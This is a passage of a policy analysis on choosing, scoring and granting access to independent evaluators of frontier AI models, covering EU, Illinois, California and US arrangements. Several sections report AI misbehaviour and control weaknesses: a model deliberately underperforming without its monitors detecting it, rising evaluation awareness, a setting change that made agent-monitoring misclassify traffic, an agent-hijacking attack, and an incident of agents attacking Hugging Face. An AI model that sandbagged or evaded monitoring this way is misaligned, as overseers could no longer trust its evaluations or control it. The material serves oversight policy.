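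Many of the critics accept that the government should sometimes block a model. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who favours stronger oversight, said limits on exporting frontier models may be justified but need clear rules and consistent standards. He asked Congress for a legal framework for testing and approving the models. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies.

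Republicans who worked on these issues in government have made similar complaints. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. He thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules were flawed but at least predictable. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the government's willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly" cut off foreign users had undermined its own programme to promote American AI exports.

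The critics have the stronger argument. The government has shown that it can delay or stop the release of the most capable models, which is the main function of a licensing authority. But it has not published approval criteria or a deadline for its decision, and a company that disagrees has no clear way to appeal. A formal licensing law would probably be slower in some cases, but developers would at least know which test they had to pass.

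Neither approach would deal with foreign models that people can download. Anthropic said that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among the models that could reproduce the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report, and an American export control can't take it off the market. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit that works on AI and national security, told Reuters it was still unclear how the administration would handle Chinese models inside the United States that are equally dangerous and have fewer guardrails.

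## Choosing the evaluator and checking its independence

Almost all the published test results in the Fable 5 case came from Anthropic, which wanted its model back on sale. A government that wants results from someone with less at stake has four main choices: its own staff, a contractor it pays, an auditor the developer pays, or a publicly funded research centre. The ratings below are rough judgements, and a good contractor may well do better than a badly staffed institute.

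| | Expertise | Speed | Secrecy | Cost to the government | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Strong where tests need secret knowledge | Fast once an agreement with the developer exists | Best | High, and continues between tests | Political pressure, and the wish to keep developers cooperative |
| Contractor paid by the government | Can be the best available on a narrow subject | Slow the first time, faster from a standing list | Good if staff have clearances | Moderate, paid per job | May also work for developers, or hope to |
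| Auditor paid by the developer | Often knows the developer's systems well | Fast | Suits trade secrets better than state secrets | Low | The developer can choose and replace it |
| Publicly funded research centre | Broad, though often less used to the newest models | Moderate | Very good | Moderate to high | Depends on the agency that sponsors it |

Government staff are the obvious choice when test questions draw on classified information, because nobody outside government has to see the questions. But the government has to keep paying its specialists between urgent cases, and outside firms learn little from tests they never see.

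Officials can hire a contractor with a rare skill for a few weeks, as UK AISI did when SpecterOps helped build its simulated network. However, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes only a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that OpenAI and Anthropic also want to use. A contractor may therefore be testing the models of a company it hopes to work for next year. The European Union's rules for its scientific panel, published on the legal database EUR-Lex, address part of this problem. Panel experts must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission pays them for the tasks the AI Office requests.

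The main argument for letting developers pay for their own audits is scale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that with private auditors, governments would not have to supply all the expertise themselves. They point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under strict terms.

The best-known warning about conflicts of interest also comes from financial auditing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the case in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* and add that, according to research on financial auditing, such incentives push findings toward what managers prefer.

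Companies can fund inspections collectively, though, instead of each paying its own inspector. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now covers cars and medical devices. An inspector paid by the whole association had less to fear from angering any one boiler owner, and an association that insured boilers would lose money if its inspectors missed a fault. AI evaluators who depend on a single client have neither that protection nor that financial incentive to find faults.

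### The research-centre proposal

Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists names three other federally funded research centres that could act as assessors under Executive Order 14409: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or non-profits usually run such centres, which do long-term technical work for a government sponsor.

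The federation's division of work between assessors and agencies is modelled on FedRAMP, the US government programme for approving cloud computing services. A cloud company normally hires its own FedRAMP assessor, but the government would pay the research centres.

The proposal acknowledges that another assessor means more time and money, but describes both as manageable, partly because the centres already work under defence contracts. This is only partly convincing, because a centre may have good security engineers who have never had to get the best performance out of a new AI agent, and its staff may be busy with other defence work. An outside check that took ten days would also use at least a third of the review, which lasts 30 days at most.

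The proposal works better as a check on the classified benchmark. A centre could examine the tasks and scoring before any model arrived, without delaying a release. The government could reduce the Defense Department's influence over the result by adding an assessor with a different sponsor, such as an Energy Department national laboratory.

### How the AI Office wants to score evaluators

The European Union has gone furthest in trying to give officials a way to score whether evaluators are "qualified and independent". On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop, and on 21 October it published a report on the discussion. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a system that would score evaluators on both their qualifications and their independence.

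A qualified evaluator needs both domain expertise, such as enough biology to tell whether a model's advice would work, and skill in running evaluations. Even a good virologist may be poor at eliciting a model's capabilities, and a skilled software engineer may miss an error in a plausible laboratory protocol.

Independence means freedom from three kinds of influence by the provider:

- **Managerial influence**, for example if the provider can appoint one of the evaluator's directors.
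- **Financial influence**, for example if the evaluator couldn't survive without the provider's fees.
- **Operational influence**, for example if the provider decides which tests the evaluator runs.

The participants liked the proposal overall but raised concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring system, and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. Those two are hard to score because influence comes in degrees. Almost any evaluator that works for developers takes some of their money, so someone has to decide how much is too much. The AI Office responded at the workshop and again in the report, which it describes as its current view and open to change, so the scores were not settled policy in October.

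The choice of participants also deserves some caution. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited applicants with experience of evaluating models with systemic risk or a record of leading work on AI governance. The AI Office could hardly have designed the system without such people, but some of them probably work for organisations that it will later score, and they would benefit from criteria that their own organisations can meet and new competitors cannot.

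The proposal applies to evaluators that providers hire. The June invitation expressly excluded the scientific panel and the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations. Those experts must meet separate criteria in Article 68(2) of the AI Act, according to the text of Article 92 on ai-act-law.eu. An evaluator could therefore meet the rules for being hired by a provider but not those for being appointed by the Commission.

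Some basic questions were still open on 27 November, when the AI Office announced another workshop, for January 2027, on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks who could grade the evaluators, whether there should be public tiers of qualification, and whether individual evaluators need cooling-off periods or rotation. It also asks how to count work an evaluator did under a confidentiality agreement. Officials who ignore such work may underrate the most experienced testers, but accepting it on trust would let evaluators claim successes that nobody can check.

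### The Code of Practice and its two exceptions

The scores matter because companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to use qualified, independent external evaluators in addition to testing their models themselves. The Code's safety chapter allows two exceptions.

The first covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. This means the provider doesn't have to pay for a full external test of a minor update. The provider must first show that the new model is similar, but a small change in training can sometimes add an unexpected ability.

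The second exception applies when the provider looks early for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. The provider can then go ahead without an external evaluator but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Strict scoring could make the second exception easier to use. If only five organisations pass and all are busy, a provider can truthfully report that it found no qualified evaluator available. Demand is also rising. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The AI Office could limit the problem by asking to see the applications a provider rejected, and by treating a short delay as better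 than no external test.

### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as one if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

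Law firms describe the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden writes that it covers the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an examination of model risks and mitigations, which sounds more like an evaluation. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with its section on frontier AI frameworks, the safety policies that developers must publish. Wilson Sonsini also limits the audit to compliance with that section. This narrower reading is safer because DLA Piper quotes the law directly, and under it a company could probably pass without the auditor testing a model.

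According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published in redacted form. The audit report covers whether the developer complied and includes recommendations. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, says in its summary of the law that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. It adds that a summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days and must also go to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

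Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also mentions detailed rules on screening auditors for conflicts of interest. But the developer picks the auditor, and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone else pays. A company with several qualified bidders could choose the one it expects to be most lenient.

The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have spent decades writing their standards, but frontier AI has no equivalent yet, so two competent auditors could reasonably look for different things in 2028.

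California has so far regulated auditors more than the audits themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site.

A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined a verification organisation as an AI auditor that a state agency had designated for its demonstrated expertise. A covered audit could check compliance with state law or assess a model against an "advanced safety standard". If the final law works similarly, a company will choose which auditor to hire from those the state has judged competent.

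The two laws should make it easier for officials to find an auditor and check its credentials. They don't appear to require developers to hire one, and Davis Wright Tremaine noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on the auditor legislation, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test, which can create a conflict of interest. Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether California should require embedded evaluators and set a standard for an adequate audit.

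### The White House accord in practice

The companies committed to less in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 than any of these laws requires. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, according to NPR. The companies promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but each could keep that promise by hiring someone to read its records, without any outsider testing a model. According to CNBC, the accord does not specify who should fund the outsiders, how much access they should have or whom they should report to.

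| Rule | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, under duties of confidentiality |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Normally the developer | The developer, and the AI Office through the Model Report |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, as the client | The developer, with a redacted report for state officials and the public |
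| White House accord | The developer | Unsettled | Unsettled |

By mid-October, the clearest public steps had come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report their findings. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. Both companies had promised before the accord to bring in evaluators, so it is hard to credit the accord with either arrangement.

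Faculty shows why an official should look at the whole business that an evaluator belongs to. It is part of Accenture, which advises large companies on using AI. If Accenture also earns significant money from work with Anthropic, a careful evaluation team at Faculty could still cause trouble for colleagues elsewhere in the group by writing a harsh report.

Another concern is how much control the developer has over what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said it redacts confidential information. Anthropic's distinction may help it build trust with a new firm, but it gives the developer the most control over reports from firms with no track record, whose independence is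 hardest for outsiders to judge.

The companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. One idea under discussion was to bar people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could also leave a small evaluator relying on a single client for most of its income.

Evaluators also need the developer's employees to speak freely. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, an evaluator may miss things if employees are afraid to talk to it, even if it has no financial conflict of interest.

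### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have started to write their own independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators embedded with them. The evaluators could not do other significant business with those companies or accept payment that depends on the findings. They would keep full editorial control, and would disclose and reduce any remaining conflicts of interest.

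The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it has serious gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to secure an invitation to the next test.

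Bak-Coleman goes too far in treating the evaluations as clearly captured, because a conflict of interest shows only that someone had a reason to be lenient. The gaps are still worth closing. A rule on pending job offers would be easy to adopt and would barely burden honest evaluators. The threat of losing future access is harder to remove while cooperation is voluntary.

### What an assurance level tells an official

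Even an independent auditor may have seen very little of the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, so an audit at the highest level could still find serious problems at the company.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly describe a particular system. At higher levels, it takes less on trust and examines more of the company.

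- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks more broadly at risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, but nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
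- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions. It isn't feasible yet either.

Suppose a developer claims that its most capable unreleased model runs only on computers with no internet connection. An AAL-1 auditor might test the system it was shown and accept the developer's description of the rest. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the network records and interview engineers. An AAL-4 audit would have to rule out that the company had hidden a second copy, which neither of these auditors could do.

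Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its model or software. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. A yearly audit of the kind Illinois requires works much better for checking management and record-keeping than for checking a classifier that the developer updates every week.

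Proposed safeguards for independence include standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors. A new oversight body would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal.

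The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain work if auditing becomes compulsory. The paper's proposals would also subject those organisations to more scrutiny, which counts in its favour. The contributors don't necessarily agree with everything in the paper.

### Scoring an evaluator with one dominant client

Suppose an evaluator called Larkfield earns $10 million a year, with $6 million coming from the developer whose model it is about to test and $4 million from a charitable foundation. Larkfield's testers are excellent, and the developer owns no part of the firm. But the developer helps choose the tests and must approve the final report.

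The AI Office's categories can be used to score the firm. The figures, 0-to-4 scale and thresholds in this example are illustrative. A firm scores 4 for financial independence if at most 5% of its income comes from the developer, 3 for up to 10%, 2 for up to 20%, 1 for up to 40%, and 0 above that.

| Criterion | Larkfield now | With editorial control and its own choice of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | 4 | 4 |
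| Evaluation skill | 4 | 4 |
| Managerial independence | 4 | 4 |
| Operational independence | 1 | 3 |
| Financial independence | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 20 | 13 | 15 |

If the pass mark is 12 points in total, Larkfield passes because its expertise offsets its dependence on one client. This is a bad way to combine the scores, because skilled testers can still hold back an unwelcome conclusion, and their skill makes the resulting report more persuasive. A better rule also requires at least 2 points on every criterion. Under that rule, Larkfield fails even after it gains control of its tests and its report.

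Suppose a critical report would raise the chance of losing the client by 25 percentage points. Larkfield's expected loss would be 0.25 × $6 million = $1.5 million, or 15% of its annual income. At the 20% limit, it would earn $2 million from the developer, and its expected loss would be $500,000, or 5% of its income.

Several common safeguards would leave that $1.5 million in place. Disclosure lets readers treat the report with suspicion but doesn't change Larkfield's incentives. Paying in advance protects the fee for this test but not next year's contract. Giving Larkfield editorial control stops the developer from rewriting the report, though Larkfield could still soften it unprompted. A two-year ban on testers taking jobs with the developer would help with those who want to move there, but the firm would still need the client.

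A second evaluator that didn't depend on the same developer would make a lenient report easier to catch. A five-year contract that the developer can't cancel would postpone the pressure to be lenient until renewal approached. Banning renewal would remove that pressure, but Larkfield would then need new clients, who might prefer a firm known for leniency.

New customers would resolve the conflict in principle. To reduce the developer's share of its income to 20% while keeping all the developer's fees, Larkfield would have to raise its other income from $4 million to $24 million. Or it could accept only $1 million from the developer and lose half its total income. Few small evaluators could do either quickly.

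The strongest remedy is to stop the developer from choosing and paying its evaluator. A public body could collect a levy from all developers, choose the evaluator for each test and pay a fixed fee. The money would still come from the industry, but an unhappy developer couldn't withhold it. Larkfield would also have to give up its direct contracts with the developer, or they would create the same pressure. It would then depend on the public body, which is a smaller problem as long as that body has no stake in whether the model passes. The developer could still make future access difficult, so this remedy works best alongside a legal duty to give the evaluator access.

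Existing rules differ in how they would treat Larkfield. If it had editorial control, it would comply with the forum's bans on ownership, other business and payment by result, though it would still have to disclose and reduce its financial conflict. The Illinois ban on a financial interest may not apply to it. Such bans typically concern holdings such as shares, and a law that has the developer hire the auditor can hardly treat every fee as disqualifying. If the Commission were appointing Larkfield under Article 92, it would have to consider the firm's recent contracts with providers, and the $6 million would be hard to overlook.

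An official should also ask where the foundation's money comes from. If its main donor holds a large stake in the developer, the remaining 40% also comes from someone with an interest in that company's success, and a score based only on fees would not reflect that.

The government could still use Larkfield's expertise. Officials could hire its specialists to design the hardest tasks, have their own staff repeat the most important runs, and leave the conclusion to someone whose income doesn't depend on the developer.

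## Agreeing access, time and confidentiality

Even an expert, independent evaluator can miss a serious problem if the developer doesn't provide the right access. In the Fable 5 case, the public product was enough to check Amazon's prompts, but not to check the suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos. An official should identify the question a report leaves open and ask for the access needed to answer it.

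### What each level of access can show

| Access | Question it can help answer after a report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Does the reported bypass work for an ordinary user? | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version with reduced safeguards | How dangerous is the model if someone gets past the protections? | Whether the model held back during the test |
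| Reasoning traces and internal activations | Did the model notice the test or hide what it was doing? | Whether more training would bring out further abilities |
| Weights and fine-tuning | What could a thief, or a customer who retrains the model, make it do? | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Training records, deployment logs and staff interviews | Why did the problem arise, and would the company have noticed it? | Anything the company didn't record or staff won't discuss |

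Testers can learn a lot from a public product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released system. The testers found two vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent into an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. These flaws were in the software around the model, so a test of the model alone would probably have missed them.

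Evaluators who ask for reduced safeguards should specify which ones. Switching off the classifiers, which run outside the model, doesn't stop the model from refusing some requests as it learned to do in training.

For UK AISI's work on biological misuse, OpenAI supplied internal policy documents, the reasoning of its monitoring models, and model variants with some protections removed. Testers who have read the policy know what the safeguards are supposed to block, which makes gaps easier to find. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the institute produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

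Reasoning traces are the notes a model writes before it answers, and activations are the numbers inside the network as it works. Both can help evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that chooses not to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites research on a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, in which the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. It also cites METR's finding that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour with access to the reasoning and 52% without it. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when prompted to, could deliberately underperform without its monitors detecting it. Evaluators therefore have a reason to ask for activations too, though methods for interpreting them are still immature.

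Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which can remove a model's refusals or sharpen one skill. Officials need fine-tuning access most when a report concerns stolen weights or when a developer plans to publish its model's weights. The evaluator doesn't necessarily need to hold the weights, because the developer can run the fine-tuning on its own machines with the evaluator's examples.

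Internal records and interviews can reveal problems that no test of the model would find. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the system was much less likely to monitor it. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

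Records also let evaluators check a company's reassuring statistics about its monitoring, because a small gap in coverage can still include the most dangerous work. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the cyber tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Terms to settle in writing

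The agreement should first identify the model version. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and an early one may be weaker than the released model. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. This is a good arrangement because evaluators can build their tests on the early version and repeat them on the final one. The agreement should also list the tools and safeguards supplied with the model and require the developer to report any changes made during the test.

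A computing budget matters because analysis can be expensive. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices in July and August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that the team used about $400,000 in API credits. OpenAI provided the credits for free and let the team query its models unusually fast, but METR took no payment. A developer that supplies the computing could end an investigation by withdrawing it, so a government should agree on a minimum in advance or pay for its own computing.

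Deployment logs raise data protection problems because they may contain customers' private conversations. The developer can remove names, keep the logs on its own computers and check any notes before the evaluators take them out of the building. It is harder to agree on how to log the evaluators' own activity in a way that would detect theft without revealing the test questions. One compromise is to record which files and systems the evaluators open, but not what they ask the model.

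For classified tests, the agreement should name the people on both sides who have security clearance. Otherwise government testers could discover a dangerous ability and have nobody at the company they could legally tell.

Evaluators also need a way to widen the scope. OpenAI set the dates that METR and Redwood could investigate and excluded its own investigation process and planned fixes. The researchers initially had two days on site. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. They got this extra access because OpenAI was willing to give it. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators any further information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. A government agreement could also name someone to settle disputes within two days, so that they don't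 use up the test period.

The parties should settle publication rights before anyone knows the results. Under the Hugging Face terms, the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The researchers say the public version omits nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

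Other contracts are more restrictive. Reuters saw one that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. By contrast, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise. The developer would see the report early and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

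They also mention clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. A government should refuse these, because the developer would be most tempted to withdraw after a bad result.

### How much time a test needs

The review under Executive Order 14409 has a fixed limit of 30 days. The EU Code of Practice instead bases the time on the work involved. Companies should give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. Companies can plan more easily around a fixed limit, but the EU approach suits unfamiliar problems better.

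The amount of time evaluators have needed or agreed to varies widely. The last two rows of the table below come from agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026. The blogger thezvi quotes and discusses these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluation | Time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Three weeks, one person | Attack part of the monitoring of internal agents |
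| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Six days on site, three people | Investigate the agents' behaviour in one incident |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Examine OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers |

The work on the Hugging Face attack took longer than the six days. The researchers first arrived on 29 July and published four weeks later, on 26 August, and they still had to delegate much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. If Apollo's six people work full time, their project will take about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's pilot at Anthropic.

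Thirty days is probably enough to run prepared cyber tests on a new model, but too short to trace a problem back through its training. Even for prepared tests, the developer's limits on computing can matter as much as the deadline. If each run takes 15.4 hours, the median for UK AISI's GPT-6.2 Astra runs, and ten days are left for testing between set-up and analysis, one machine could complete 15 runs in sequence and ten machines could complete 150. If the model failed all 15 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. If it failed all 150, the upper limit would be about 2%.

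### Embedded evaluation and the September pledges

An embedded team doesn't have to renegotiate access each time something goes wrong. Regulators already embed staff in other industries. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, note that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and that a bank regulator has a continuous presence at the largest American banks.

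They recommend that embedded evaluators start with three subjects: how a company monitors its internal agents, what controls restrict them, and whether models behave as intended throughout their development and use. The evaluators should have a continuous presence and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A senior employee responsible for safety would have to answer for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board. In time, the worst unresolved cases would go to a government body.

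Keeping evaluators on site continuously is expensive but well justified, because a visiting team's findings can go out of date quickly. Resident evaluators can also check whether a promised fix still works after the next change.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an external team with ongoing access. The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-like access on 12 September, and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

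Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and another source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Faculty's terms at Anthropic were also unsettled that month.

Meanwhile, evaluators were trying to set their own terms. By October, more than 200 researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. The letter calls for broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation, as well as the independence rules described earlier. Apollo Research has published principles for embedded evaluations, which the European Commission gives as an example of what a proposal could cover.

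OpenAI's November agreements show what access evaluators could get. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

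METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR proposed. METR may also do a second, probably broader assessment, but its scope hasn't been agreed. Transluce, a research non-profit, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though both sides intend a follow-up with broader access, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, specialises in analysing what happens inside models. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than outside scrutiny.

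Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual team members and choose which staff those members interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the article's criticism relies largely on the published terms. thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

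The critics are right that these agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because employees can normally speak to colleagues without the company choosing which ones. Even so, the assessments could produce useful evidence about training and monitoring, and OpenAI has published enough of the terms for outsiders to judge them.

The AI Office's workshop in January 2027 will cover many of the same disputes. Participants will discuss what access evaluators need, which the invitation suggests could include internal-only models, incident records and advance notice of new training methods. They will also discuss how to widen an evaluation's scope and resolve arguments about it, how long a provider should be able to delay publication, and whether evaluators should be able to publish a list of the access they were granted and refused. The answers could influence what the Commission expects from companies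 that sign the Code, but the invitation doesn't create any duties.

### Leaks, capture and dependence on goodwill

Developers worry most about leaks. Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations about unrelated products or learn engineering techniques that would help a competitor. Company-managed devices, restricted permissions and separate offices reduce this risk. Reuters reports that another measure under discussion is having employees observe the evaluators as they work. This could catch an evaluator stealing information, but staff may be less candid in front of a colleague who might report back to management.

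Cooling-off periods would stop evaluators from moving straight to a rival developer. Some senior American bank examiners already face a one-year restriction on taking paid work from banks they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that an embedded evaluator under strong enough restrictions might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee who is free to join a competitor.

Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also begin to see its problems as its managers do, or hope to work there. Koivula and Tlaie warn about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have evaluated. A cooling-off period that also covers the host company addresses this, and rotation limits how long anyone stays, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. A team of four could replace one person every six months, so that each member serves two years and three experienced people always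 remain. Charnock et al. also suggest that colleagues outside the company periodically review the embedded team's findings.

Evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to fix. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting, though they stand by their conclusions. Few evaluators have been so open about this pressure, but others probably feel it too.

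When a developer refuses access, it would help for the evaluator to disclose what it asked for, the developer's reason for refusing and the question that remained unanswered. Readers could then tell whether the evaluator had found no problem or had been unable to look. But a developer can still decline to renew the agreement. Officials without a legal right of access should at least ask for the embedded team's unredacted report.

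### Testing without exposing either side's secrets

In some tests, both the government and the developer have secrets to protect. The government may be unable to show a developer its questions about weapons, and the developer doesn't want its weights on a government computer. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

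One technique that could achieve this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't normally look inside. A test could work as follows:

1. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test and agree on what it may reveal.
2. The chip produces a signed proof that it has loaded that exact program.
3. After checking the proof, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the government sends the encrypted questions.
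4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the model and marks its answers.
5. Only the agreed result comes out, such as "31 of 50 tasks solved", and the program erases the rest.

The enclave can also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights. If the developer provides the fingerprint of the model it later releases, officials can check that the released model is the version they tested.

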